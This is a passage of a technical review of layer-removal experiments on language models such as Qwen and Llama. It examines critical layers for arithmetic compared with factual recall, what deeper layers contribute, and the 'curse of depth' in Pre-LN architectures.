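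Experiments that remove a single layer support the same conclusion. Shrestha and colleagues found that when mathematics and code scores dropped sharply in Qwen and Llama, the text mostly remained fluent and free of repetition. Removing layer 24 of Mistral instead made its output much more repetitive without reducing accuracy, because the model gave a valid answer before it began to ramble.

### Changing how tokens are picked

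If looping came only from how the program picks tokens, a different setting might fix it. Wang and colleagues tried several settings on Qwen3-8B with AIME24. Besides the temperature, they varied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, and a frequency penalty, which grows each time a token appears. The scores below are averages over the three removal methods, with up to 8,192 tokens of thinking.

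| Setting | Value | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 36.3% | 8.5% |
| | 0.7 | 48.1% | 12.2% |
| | 1.0 | 44.8% | 14.8% |
| | 1.5 | 22.6% | 1.5% |
| | 2.0 | 0.4% | 0% |
| Repetition penalty | 1.0 (none) | 47.8% | 14.4% |
| | 1.1 | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| | 1.5 | 12.2% | 0% |
| Frequency penalty | 0 (none) | 43.3% | 17.8% |
| | 0.1 | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| | 0.9 | 1.1% | 0% |

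None of the sampling settings Wang and colleagues tried did much better than the ordinary ones, and the stronger penalties did much worse. They conclude that removing layers causes a deeper deficit that changes in sampling can't correct.

The temperature results support this up to a point. The repetition penalties are a much weaker test, because a correct solution to a mathematics problem has to reuse the same digits, variable names and equals signs dozens of times, and the penalties discourage all of them. These experiments also didn't test the intact model with the same settings, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from the penalty and how much from the missing layers. Fine-tuning provides better evidence, since it almost eliminates the loops without restoring the model's original ability.

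### How much each explanation accounts for

After many layers are removed without retraining, the contrast between MMLU and GSM8K is probably due mostly to how the model has to answer. Short factual answers fail along with mathematics when the model has to write them, and some of the models can't produce a sentence, so scores near zero in these experiments are poor evidence about reasoning.

After small cuts, when the model still writes fluently, damage to particular skills explains more of the lost score. The first-token test shows that arithmetic gets worse even when no writing is involved, and the written solutions follow sensible plans but contain multiplication errors. These errors accumulate across steps, which makes the loss larger. A model that gets one product in ten wrong will fail about 41% of problems that need five products. Both explanations are needed, and nobody has measured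 how much of the loss each explains.

Differences in guessing level also exaggerate the contrast. Suppose a model scores 69% on two tests, one with four options and one with written answers, and layer removal destroys 40% of what it knows on each. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, its multiple-choice score falls 18 points to 51%, while its written score falls 28 points to 41%. This is easy to correct by measuring the share of the lead over guessing that is lost, which is 40% on both tests.

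Difficulty is harder to correct for. AIME24 problems are both harder than GSM8K problems and longer to solve, so either difficulty or length could explain the steeper fall on AIME24. An intact model may also get many hard problems right only narrowly, and it loses those first under any kind of damage. None of these experiments matched mathematics and knowledge questions for how confidently the intact model answered them, so mathematics may appear fragile partly because the model found those questions hard to begin with.

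## Do some layers serve only some tasks?

Layer removal damages arithmetic even when the model has to write only one token. The damage could come from losing particular layers that do arithmetic, or from losing any layers at all. Researchers try to distinguish these two causes by comparing damage profiles, which plot the accuracy lost on a task against the position of the removed layer.

### What the profiles could look like

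Suppose experimenters remove layer X from a model, test the model on mathematics and trivia, then put X back and repeat the tests with layer Y removed. These invented losses, in percentage points, show three possible results.

| If layers are | Maths, without X | Trivia, without X | Maths, without Y | Trivia, without Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Shared, but unequal in importance | 60 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
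| Specific to certain tasks | 60 | 3 | 5 | 40 |

If layers are interchangeable, the profiles are flat, because only the number of missing layers matters. If all tasks use the same layers but some layers matter more, the profiles peak in the same places, although the peaks may be higher for one task. If some layers serve only some tasks, the profiles peak in different places.

Testing one layer alone can't show whether it serves mathematics specifically or serves trivia too, because mathematics loses far more than trivia in both cases. Suppose removing a layer does some amount of general damage, and each task's loss grows with that damage at its own rate. Trivia might not suffer until the damage is large. Removing a layer could then ruin mathematics and leave trivia almost untouched, even if the layer had no special connection to mathematics.

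But on this account, if removing X hurts mathematics more than removing Y does, X must have the larger d, so removing X can't hurt trivia less than removing Y. The last row of the table contradicts this, so a difference in how fragile the tasks are can't explain the result. Neuropsychologists call this kind of result a double dissociation, in which one lesion harms task A but spares task B, and another does the reverse.

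Studies of brain damage face the same problem. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites 2005 work by Varley and colleagues on patients who had lost much of their grammar but could still do arithmetic, including sums with a nested structure. This shows that arithmetic can survive without intact grammar. To rule out that grammar is just easier to damage, researchers would also need patients with impaired arithmetic but intact grammar.

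### The critical layers for mathematics

Nepal and colleagues compared mathematics with factual recall in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. They tested four variants of each:

- the base model, with pre-training only
- an instruction-tuned model
- a distilled model, which had learned from the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1
- a model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check

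They removed each layer in turn from all eight models and tested the resulting models on 1,000 GSM8K problems, all 500 MATH500 problems and 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

In Qwen, removing layer 23 lowered mathematics scores the most, and removing nearby layers had smaller effects. In Llama, the large drops came from removing layer 15 or 18. Removing one of these critical layers cut mathematics accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, no layer stood out, and the most damaging removal lowered accuracy by only 10–30%.

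The TriviaQA range presumably leaves out the earliest layers. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text, so it could hardly have answered trivia questions. The earliest layers therefore seem to serve every task that involves writing.

The models missing a critical layer still wrote fluently. Nepal and colleagues give the example of a reader who gets through 8 pages in 20 minutes and has 120 pages to read, which takes 5 hours. Without layer 23, Qwen found the correct rate of 0.4 pages a minute, but then wrote that 120 / 0.4 = 2,400 instead of 300, and that 2,400 minutes is 30 hours instead of 40. Without layer 15, Llama wrote that 20 / 8 = 4 instead of 2.5, correctly multiplied 120 by 4, and then wrote that 480 / 60 = 96 instead of 8. All four mistakes are in division, and both methods would have given the right answer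 with correct arithmetic.

Longer answers don't fully explain the contrast with trivia. The base Llama model was told to think step by step on both kinds of question, and the distilled models had to reason before answering on both, yet TriviaQA still showed no critical layer. The more lenient marking on TriviaQA could still explain the contrast.

Nepal and colleagues also removed the attention and feed-forward parts separately from the instruction-tuned models. In layer 23 of Qwen and layer 15 of Llama, both parts contributed to the loss. In layer 18 of Llama, removing the feed-forward part did almost as much harm as removing the whole layer, while removing attention did little. Llama's layers 15 and 18 are both critical for mathematics but probably contribute in different ways.

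### The same layers after further training

The critical layers were the same in all four variants of each model. They were also the same across MATH500's five difficulty levels and seven subject areas, so they don't seem specific to one branch of mathematics. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training determines which layers are critical and that later training largely leaves this unchanged.

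Song and colleagues found something similar when they compared Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled version on GSM8K. Removing an early or middle layer could lower either model's accuracy by 60 percentage points or more, although the distilled model's accuracy fell slightly less when deeper layers were removed.

This stability is partly to be expected, because post-training adjusts the weights of an existing model, so the variants start with the same layers doing the same work. The eight models, whose profiles match within each family, are therefore closer to two independent observations than to eight. These results do not show whether a model trained from scratch on the same data would develop its critical layers in the same positions.

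Nepal and colleagues tried to explain why these layers matter by sorting the tokens' vectors into groups at every layer. They compared each layer's grouping with the first layer's using normalised mutual information, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The score fell sharply around layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama on a prompt of 14 solved mathematics problems, but it stayed high throughout on a prompt of 20 trivia questions with answers.

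They suggest that the critical layers bring together different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. But they call the analysis exploratory, and the trivia prompt contained fewer kinds of token. Each of the two regions covers six layers, of which only one or two are critical, so regrouping tokens can't be enough to make a layer critical.

### Mathematics needs more than its critical layers

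Llama's mathematical ability doesn't depend only on layers 15 and 18, because keeping both doesn't protect it. Wang and colleagues list the first ten layers that Block Influence selects for removal from Llama-3.1-8B. They are layers 20 to 29 when Block Influence is measured on books. When it is measured on mathematics problems, the first eight still don't include 15 or 18.

An eight-layer cut chosen this way should therefore leave both critical layers in place. Yet, as described earlier, the instruction-tuned version could solve almost no GSM8K problems after Shrestha and colleagues made such a cut. Some of that loss reflects damage to the model's writing in general, but the remaining layers, including 15 and 18, were not enough to solve the problems.

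Removing one layer at a time tends to miss this dependence when layers can compensate for one another. Shrestha and colleagues therefore describe their single-layer tests as diagnostic, not as predictions of what happens when more layers are removed.

Block Influence can also be low for a critical layer. Wang and colleagues measured it in s1.1-7B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they used text from books, layer 23 came tenth in the removal order, ahead of 18 of the other 27 layers. When they used mathematics problems, it wasn't among the first ten. If layer 23 is as critical in s1.1-7B as in the other Qwen2.5 variants, its small effect on the residual stream for ordinary prose is a poor guide to its importance for arithmetic.

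### Layer 17 and multiple choice

Shi and colleagues measured how removing layers affects accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only for four neighbouring layers of Llama-3-8B. They chose layers around the point where the right answer first ranks above the other options inside the model. The table shows accuracy after each removal, including when layers 17 and 18 were removed together. PIQA asks which of two methods would work for an everyday physical task.

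| Test | Options | Without 16 | Without 17 | Without 18 | Without 19 | Without 17 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Usually 4 | 82.8% | 72.3% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 55.0% |
| ARC-Easy | Usually 4 | 92.8% | 84.7% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 68.0% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 68.5% | 47.4% | 65.0% | 71.9% | 37.6% |
| MMLU | 4 | 64.4% | 57.0% | 61.4% | 64.7% | 41.4% |
| PIQA | 2 | 80.3% | 80.6% | 80.9% | 79.9% | 77.1% |
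| WinoGrande | 2 | 57.2% | 58.1% | 56.8% | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| BoolQ | 2 | 77.9% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 78.0% |

The results don't include the intact model's scores, so the best comparison is with the other single removals. Without layer 17, the HellaSwag score was 21 points below the average for the other three removals, ARC-Challenge was 10 points below, ARC-Easy 8 and MMLU 7. Scores on PIQA, WinoGrande and BoolQ were no lower than the average for those removals.

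Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to a bottleneck just before the model selects an answer. But if every multiple-choice decision depended on layer 17, scores on PIQA and BoolQ should have fallen too.

Scores fell on the tests with four options and held on those with two. Subject matter explains this split less well, since HellaSwag and PIQA both test everyday common sense but only HellaSwag's score fell. Layer 17 may therefore help the model compare several options, or connect its choice to the right label, and have little to do with the question's subject. Testing the same questions with two options and then with four would help settle this.

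Of the two-option tests, PIQA is better evidence than WinoGrande. WinoGrande scores were only 7 or 8 points above guessing, so they had little room to fall. PIQA scores were around 30 points above guessing and fell only about three points even when both layers were missing.

### Comparing the layers across studies

These studies appear to count layers from zero, so layer 23 is the twenty-fourth. The models have different numbers of layers, so the table also gives each layer's relative depth, with the last layer at 100%. The table lists layers that stood out, but not all of them meet the definition of a critical layer.

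| Model | Layer | Depth | What suffered without it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 of 28 | 86% | GSM8K, MATH500 | Nepal and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23 of 28 | 86% | Matching brackets in code | Shrestha and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 6, 23 and 35 of 36 | 19%, 67%, 100% | GSM8K | Song and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 and 18 of 32 | 50%, 59% | GSM8K, MATH500 | Nepal and colleagues |
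| Llama-3-8B | 17 of 32 | 56% | ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU | Shi and colleagues |

Layer 23 appears in the results for both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but the matching number is a coincidence. The layer is near the end of Qwen2.5-7B but two thirds of the way through Qwen3-8B, and the two models were trained differently.

Song and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K prompts with one or four worked examples. The effect of removing each layer was similar for both, and removing the most important layers lowered the score by more than 50 percentage points. Within layer 35, removing a single attention head usually had little effect, though for some heads it lowered the score by about 60 points. Song and colleagues call these reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the model's last layer, and in other models the last layer helps turn vectors into next-token probabilities. Removing it might damage any written answer,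 so a test on writing that involves no reasoning is needed to support the name.

Layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B serves more than mathematics, since removing it also causes the bracket errors described earlier. Arithmetic and bracket matching may use different parts of the layer. Several researchers worked on both Qwen2.5 studies, so a replication by another group would be useful.

In Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the layers that matter for mathematics and multiple choice all lie between 15 and 18. It is simpler to suppose that both tasks use the same middle layers than that mathematics and knowledge have separate regions that happen to be next to each other. However, these are two different models, and a difference of one or two layers could matter.

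### Almost every layer matters on hard problems

Wang and colleagues removed layers one at a time from s1.1-7B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on AIME24 competition problems with different limits on thinking. Almost every layer mattered, and removing just one often made performance substantially worse. They conclude that this kind of reasoning depends on layers throughout the model rather than on a few.

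This seems to contradict the finding of a few critical layers, especially because s1.1-7B comes from the Qwen2.5-7B family. But the same underlying damage can produce both patterns if errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose the intact model gets 99.8% of steps right, losing an ordinary layer lowers this to 99%, and losing a critical layer lowers it to 93%. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the chances of a correct answer are:

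| Model | 8-step problem | 100-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 82% |
| Ordinary layer removed | 92% | 37% |
| Critical layer removed | 56% | 0.07% |

In this invented example, removing an ordinary layer lowers the score by 6 points on the short problem and 45 points on the long one. The critical layer therefore stands out on the short problem, while almost every layer looks essential on the long one. The example shows why a profile measured on AIME24 can't refute one measured on GSM8K.

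Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, report results that seem to point the other way. Their method tries removing each layer in turn, keeps the removal that gives the highest accuracy on a set of validation questions, and repeats the search on the shortened model. Removing one layer raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 39% to 59% on GSM8K-Hard, a selection of GSM8K problems with more than five premises. Accuracy held up through more removals on MMLU and ARC-Easy than on GSM8K-Hard, and the best number of layers to remove varied between tests.

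The low starting score makes the improvement hard to interpret. The intact model may have known how to solve many of the problems but failed to give answers in the required form, which the removal could have fixed. The result does at least show that not every layer improves every test score. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) similarly reports that, in models that process images and text, disabling certain layers improved performance on some tasks, while disabling any layer reduced performance on others.

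A useful follow-up would be to remove the layers chosen for GSM8K-Hard and test the model on MMLU, then do the reverse. If each cut harmed the other task much more than the one it was chosen for, that would be good evidence of specialisation.

### Is there a layer that only knowledge needs?

None of these studies shows a layer whose removal harms knowledge tasks but not mathematics. Nepal and colleagues found layers that were critical for mathematics but none that were critical for TriviaQA, which is only half of a double dissociation. Their results could mean that some layers specialise in mathematics, or that both tasks use the same layers and TriviaQA scores are less sensitive to their removal.

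The early layers don't seem to serve only some tasks. Llama-3.1-8B needs them for the key–value lookup test, but without the first two it also can't write coherent text, so it must need them for mathematics as well.

In LLaMA-1 7B, an older model, lookup accuracy fell when Song and colleagues removed one of the first two layers, and also when they removed layer 8 or layer 10. They traced part of the loss at layer 8 to individual attention heads, each accounting for up to five percentage points. They didn't compare these losses with the model's performance on mathematics, so the results don't show whether layers 8 and 10 matter more for lookup. Lookup here means finding something in the prompt, which is different from recalling a fact learned in training.

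Song and colleagues came closer to testing recall by giving Llama-3.1-8B science questions with and without supporting evidence. Removing layers, especially middle and deeper ones, did less harm when the model had the evidence. The model might use those layers to recall facts that the prompt doesn't supply. But the evidence also made the questions easier, and a model can take more damage of any kind and still answer an easier question.

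The closest match to a double dissociation comes from combining the two Llama studies. In Llama-3-8B, the HellaSwag score was 47.4% without layer 17 and 65.0% without layer 18. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 was critical for mathematics and layer 17 apparently wasn't. If one model showed both patterns, general damage couldn't explain them, because each layer would matter more for a different task.

Even then, the result might reflect a difference between mathematics and choosing among four options, rather than between mathematics and knowledge. A better experiment would test every layer from 14 to 19 of one Llama model on sums and factual questions, all with one-token answers. It should also include sums and factual questions that the intact model answers with similar confidence.

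Different kinds of reasoning may also depend on different layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) divides a model into groups of layers and tests how sensitive each group is to having its weights stored less precisely. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, performance on GSM8K was most sensitive to changes in the layers that the paper associates with turning the problem into an abstract form. Performance on three tests of logic was most sensitive to changes in a different group. This separation between two kinds of reasoning looks more like a double dissociation than the comparison of mathematics with trivia does, but the pattern varied between models.

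Differences between profiles can also come from the text used to measure the damage. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that predicting GSM8K text depends more on early layers, relative to late ones, than predicting Wikipedia text does. They found this difference in five models. In three of those models, they broke the difference down by token type and found it only in whitespace tokens.

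Spaces and line breaks are poor evidence that early layers specialise in mathematics. Li and colleagues argue that researchers should report the token mix, measure the damage for each token type and check that the difference remains when both texts have the same mix. Their result concerns token prediction, so it doesn't directly undermine the accuracy profiles for GSM8K and TriviaQA, but those profiles have a similar weakness because the two tests require different kinds of output.

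### Separate circuits in shared layers

Specialisation may exist on a smaller scale than a layer. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies small sets of attention heads that matter for particular tasks. Removing the five most important heads for a task greatly reduced performance on it, but left scores on general tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag relatively unaffected. Removing a whole layer takes out all its heads and its feed-forward part together, so it can't reveal specialisation among the heads.

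Kisako and colleagues looked for circuits, small networks of connections between a model's parts that are enough to perform a task. They tested five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families on arithmetic and on language tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. In their main analysis, they kept the 2.5% of connections that contributed most to each task. They then checked whether the circuit for one task could also perform another.

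Circuits for sums in digits and sums in words were similar, but arithmetic and language circuits mostly couldn't do each other's tasks. Calculating a sum and merely spelling it out in words used different circuits, so the input alone didn't determine the circuit. Two such circuits can use the same layer, and removing that layer would damage both. Kisako and colleagues caution that circuits with little overlap may still depend on each other, since a few shared connections could matter for several tasks.

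## What do the deeper layers contribute?

Arithmetic and language can use different circuits inside the same layer, so a layer's position is only a rough guide to what it does. Position still matters for layer removal because most methods take layers mainly from the second half of the model. Removing these layers can ruin a model's ability to do mathematics while leaving its MMLU score about the same. To explain this, some researchers think the deeper layers carry out complex computation. Others think these layers mostly adjust the prediction of the next token, or that training never makes much use of them.

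### Complex computation

A transformer runs each token through its layers once. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, the model must either fit the steps into successive layers or write out the intermediate results. Deeper layers can build on the work of all the earlier ones, so they are the natural place for the most complex steps. Gromov and colleagues favoured this view because performance on mathematics fell as soon as they began removing layers. Song and colleagues reached the same view because GSM8K accuracy fell when they removed middle and deep layers.

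The best evidence that depth can matter in this way comes from models trained from scratch. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated word problems in which quantities depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of each school. They kept the sums easy by using arithmetic modulo 23, in which 17 + 13 equals 7. They trained small GPT-2-style models on problems needing up to 21 operations and tested them on problems needing up to 32.

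| Layers | Width of the stream | Average accuracy on all tests | Accuracy with 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 68.6% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 82.2% |
| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 84.3% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 87.4% |

The four-layer model had about twice as many parameters as each of the others and did far worse. But most of the benefit of adding layers came from the first few. Going from 8 layers to 20 added less than four points to the average.

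Ye and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's vectors which quantities it needed for the answer. In the 20-layer model, the shallower layers held this information for quantities one step away from the question. For quantities more steps away, the probes became accurate only in deeper layers. The model apparently traced these steps layer by layer before writing anything.

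Ye and colleagues add that a model would need less depth if the solutions it was trained on spelled out this planning, and that one layer might carry out several steps. Their models were also trained only on these problems. A large language model has more layers and is trained mostly on text that contains little mathematics, so it may learn to use its depth differently.

The evidence from layer removal is less consistent. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally relies heavily on the deeper layers. But when they compared Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled version on GSM8K, they concluded that reasoning forms mainly in the shallow to middle layers and that the deeper ones stabilise it. This second conclusion is close to the view that deeper layers mostly adjust an existing result.

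### Adjusting the next token

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) make the strongest case for that view. They worked mainly with GSM8K problems and Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. In the first half of the model, each layer's contribution was a fairly steady fraction of the residual stream's length. The fraction dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

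The contributions changed direction at the same place. Through much of the first half, they pointed partly against the existing stream, which suggests that these layers were erasing information. From the middle onwards, they pointed partly along it, strengthening what was already there.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. They ran a text through the intact model and recorded every layer's contribution, then ran the same text with one layer skipped. For each later layer, they calculated

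change = |contribution after skipping − original contribution| / |original contribution|

A value of 0 means skipping the layer made no difference to the later one, and a value of 1 means the change was as large as the original contribution. Each value is the maximum over tokens and problems, so a layer that matters only occasionally still shows up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, yet the layers there mattered about as much for the final prediction as those in the first half. Csordás and colleagues infer that the second-half layers do important work but mostly don't build on one another's results.

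In a variant of the experiment, they skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect only on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half, apart from a few at the very top, had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. It also changed the predictions for those tokens much less than skipping a layer in the first half did. The deeper layers therefore don't seem to compute intermediate results that the model uses for later tokens.

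Removing deep layers can still do harm when a model has to write a solution. The experiment fed the model the same text both times, so it didn't test what happens when a damaged model writes a wrong digit and then has to work from it. Through such errors, removing a deep layer can affect later tokens even if the layer barely affects them directly.

Many of these measurements use ten random GSM8K problems. Taking the maximum can reveal a rare use of a layer only if one of the ten problems includes it. However, the pattern was similar in the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and, more weakly, in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

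Qwen3-32B was partly an exception. Its late layers also had little effect on later tokens, but its early layers hardly built on one another either. They seemed to collect information separately until about layer 40, where the model began to combine it across tokens.

### Where adjustment begins

Whether half the model only adjusts predictions depends on how researchers measure the change. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applies three measures to the Qwen2.5 family. The first finds the layer where contributions begin to strengthen the residual stream. The other two use the logit lens to compare each layer's prediction with the final one. The second finds where the gap between them falls below half its maximum, and the third finds where their five most probable tokens first overlap by more than 30%. The table gives each of these layers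 as a share of the model's depth, measured on GSM8K.

| Model | Contributions strengthen the stream | Gap to the final prediction halves | Top tokens start to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By the last measure, the intermediate predictions share few top tokens with the final prediction until near the last layer. Adjusting the prediction can therefore include determining which token ranks first, a much larger change than refining the probabilities of already chosen tokens.

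The difference matters for arithmetic because layer 23, the critical layer for mathematics in Qwen2.5-7B, falls between the change in direction at layer 20 and the changes in the lens measures at layers 25 and 26. Layer 23 therefore adjusts an existing prediction by the definition based on direction, while the prediction is still forming by those based on the lens measures.

Hu and colleagues warn that the lens measures can be unstable. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one measure put the transition at layer 20 on HellaSwag but at layer 1 on GSM8K. A measure that varies this much between tests can't locate a boundary precisely, though the average pattern across models is more regular.

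### Depth and difficulty

If deeper layers did the later steps of a calculation, harder problems should make more use of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

d = Σ (l × e_l) / Σ e_l

where l is a layer's position and e_l is its effect on the processing of later tokens or on their predictions. If four layers have equal effects, the score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4, or 2.5. If the effects are 3, 3, 1 and 1, it falls to 2.0, because the early layers now count for more.

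The score didn't rise with problem difficulty in MATH, a collection of competition problems, or with the number of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together. It was calculated on 20 examples for each difficulty level and each number of steps.

Another test replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector that carried no specific information, to measure how deep into the model that token still mattered. In an arithmetic example, every number mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly mattered after that. The numbers for later steps didn't matter at deeper layers than those for earlier steps, so the model wasn't working through the calculation in order from layer to layer.

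Hu and colleagues also found that models use a similar amount of their depth on HellaSwag, GSM8K and the much harder AIME24. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of their lens measures put the depth used at layer 25 on all three. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their depth than the models they were trained from. Their better reasoning therefore seems to come from writing more steps rather than from doing more in each pass through the layers.

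These results are evidence against the idea that large models solve multi-step problems in a single pass, but they are weaker evidence about the arithmetic at each written step. A hard problem may only need more steps, each no harder than a step in an easy problem. The depth score also measures only effects on later tokens, so it might not change at all if the deeper layers did extra work on the current token, such as choosing an exact digit.

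Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic, and the results help reconcile their findings with those of Ye and colleagues. These models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, but when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem, its use of depth barely changed. So a transformer can learn to spread a calculation over its layers, but training on general text doesn't seem to teach it to do so, and a little fine-tuning may not be enough.

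### Reading answers before the model writes

If a large model does little multi-step work in one pass, the answer to a reasoning question shouldn't be available before the model starts writing. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this. They compared 16 models on 24 benchmark tests, but examined the internals of at most three models for any one question.

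Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. The questions came from two knowledge tests, SciQ and BioMixQA, and two reasoning tests, LogiQA and MathQA. At every layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict the correct option from the vector at the end of the prompt. On the knowledge tests, probe accuracy rose through the middle and late layers of all three models. On the reasoning tests, probe accuracy for Llama and OLMo stayed close to the score from always picking the most common answer letter.

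In Qwen, by contrast, accuracy on the reasoning tests began to rise at around layer 20 and finished 18 points above that baseline on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA. Accuracy rose 22 points on BioMixQA and 69 on SciQ. The gains on LogiQA and BioMixQA are therefore similar, and most of the difference between the reasoning tests and the other two comes from SciQ, which may just be an easier test.

The two kinds of test used different prompt templates, which could have caused the gap, so Wang, Wang and colleagues ran every test with both templates and still found the gap. The number of near-zero values in the early layers also varied between tests, but mostly because the prompts ended differently.

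Asking for a chain of thought raised the average reasoning score of 14 of the 16 models and the average knowledge score of nine, but only the change in reasoning scores was statistically significant. This fits the idea that models recall many facts within a single pass but need to write out their reasoning. The right answers to the knowledge questions became readable in fairly late layers, which fits poorly with the claim that knowledge belongs mainly to shallow layers. However, the models might have held the information in earlier layers at another position in the text, and the study did not remove any layers to test which ones the answers depended on.

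### Layers that training leaves underused

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of deeper layers to Pre-LN, a design used in most language models. Pre-LN normalises each layer's input but not the stream itself, which lets the stream outgrow the contributions of late layers, as described earlier.

They explain what this does during training by looking at how a layer's output responds to a small change in its input. If the layer computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN is the normalisation, the derivative is

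I + f′ · LN′

I is the identity matrix, which passes the change through untouched. The second term is the layer's own response. LN′ is roughly proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the spread of the values in the stream, so doubling σ roughly halves the response. Once σ is large enough, the layer has almost no effect.

How little the deeper layers contribute depends on how fast the residual stream grows. Assuming random and independent values, Sun, Song and colleagues prove that the stream's variance (σ²) grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially. Only exponential growth would mean that layers in a very deep network do almost nothing, and they regard growth in proportion to depth as healthy. This range is too wide for the proof alone to show which case applies to a real model, so the argument rests mostly on the measurements.

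The clearest measurement comes from two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where they normalise the stream. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first caused little loss on ARC-Easy. In the Post-LN model, which normalises the stream after each addition, the early layers mattered little and the deeper ones were important. BERT-Large, a much older Post-LN model, showed the same pattern on a reading test. Where a model normalises the stream can therefore change which layers it depends on.

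Sun, Song and colleagues also removed single layers from Qwen3, Llama-2 and DeepSeek models and found that many deep layers had little effect. But they tested these models on MMLU, the benchmark on which removing late layers lowers scores the least. They might have found many of the same layers useful if they had used GSM8K. Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 open models, those with more layers scored better, even after accounting for layer width, so the extra layers may still contribute, even if inefficiently.

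### Tests of the remedies

Sun, Song and colleagues propose a correction called LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input to layer l by √l, so the input to layer 16 is divided by 4. In their 130-million-parameter model, variance in the last layer was about 175 without the correction and about 25 with it. The correction also lowered the perplexity of a one-billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71 and the loss of a seven-billion-parameter model from 2.69 to 2.50. Removing deep layers did more damage to the corrected 130-million-parameter model than to the uncorrected one, which suggests that the corrected model relied on them more.

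The seven-billion-parameter run used only 20 billion tokens, about one hundredth of the number used to train Llama 2. The method also has a drawback: giving a deep layer a smaller input slows the growth of the residual stream, but it also reduces the layer's contribution unless the weights grow to compensate.

A later paper, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), reports that LayerNorm Scaling didn't improve the use of later layers on any of three measures and instead concentrated computation in earlier layers. Models that started small and gained layers during training did use more of their depth, even when trained with LayerNorm Scaling.

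*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested several designs with up to 512 layers. LayerNorm Scaling began to do worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN kept improving up to 256. The paper's new method, LayerRoPE, was the only one whose loss fell almost steadily up to 512 layers, and it still had the lowest loss when each method used its best learning rate. These networks are far deeper than the 32-layer models in most removal experiments, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from LayerNorm Scaling at ordinary depths.

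Chen and Wei (2026) returned to Post-LN in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, using a different kind of bypass around each layer. Their models trained at more than 1,000 layers and beat Pre-LN at every depth tested from 64 to 1,024. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces the normalisation with a bounded function and proves that this gives lower variance than LayerNorm Scaling, but only for some settings.

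Later work supports the diagnosis better than it supports the first remedy. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that deeper Pre-LN models used their layers less effectively in controlled training runs. *DepthBench* (2026) distinguishes training a deep model successfully from making good use of its later layers. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence that a remedy has made the model use its deep layers better, and it doesn't show whether arithmetic would still be the first ability to fail when layers are removed.

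### A model with spare early layers

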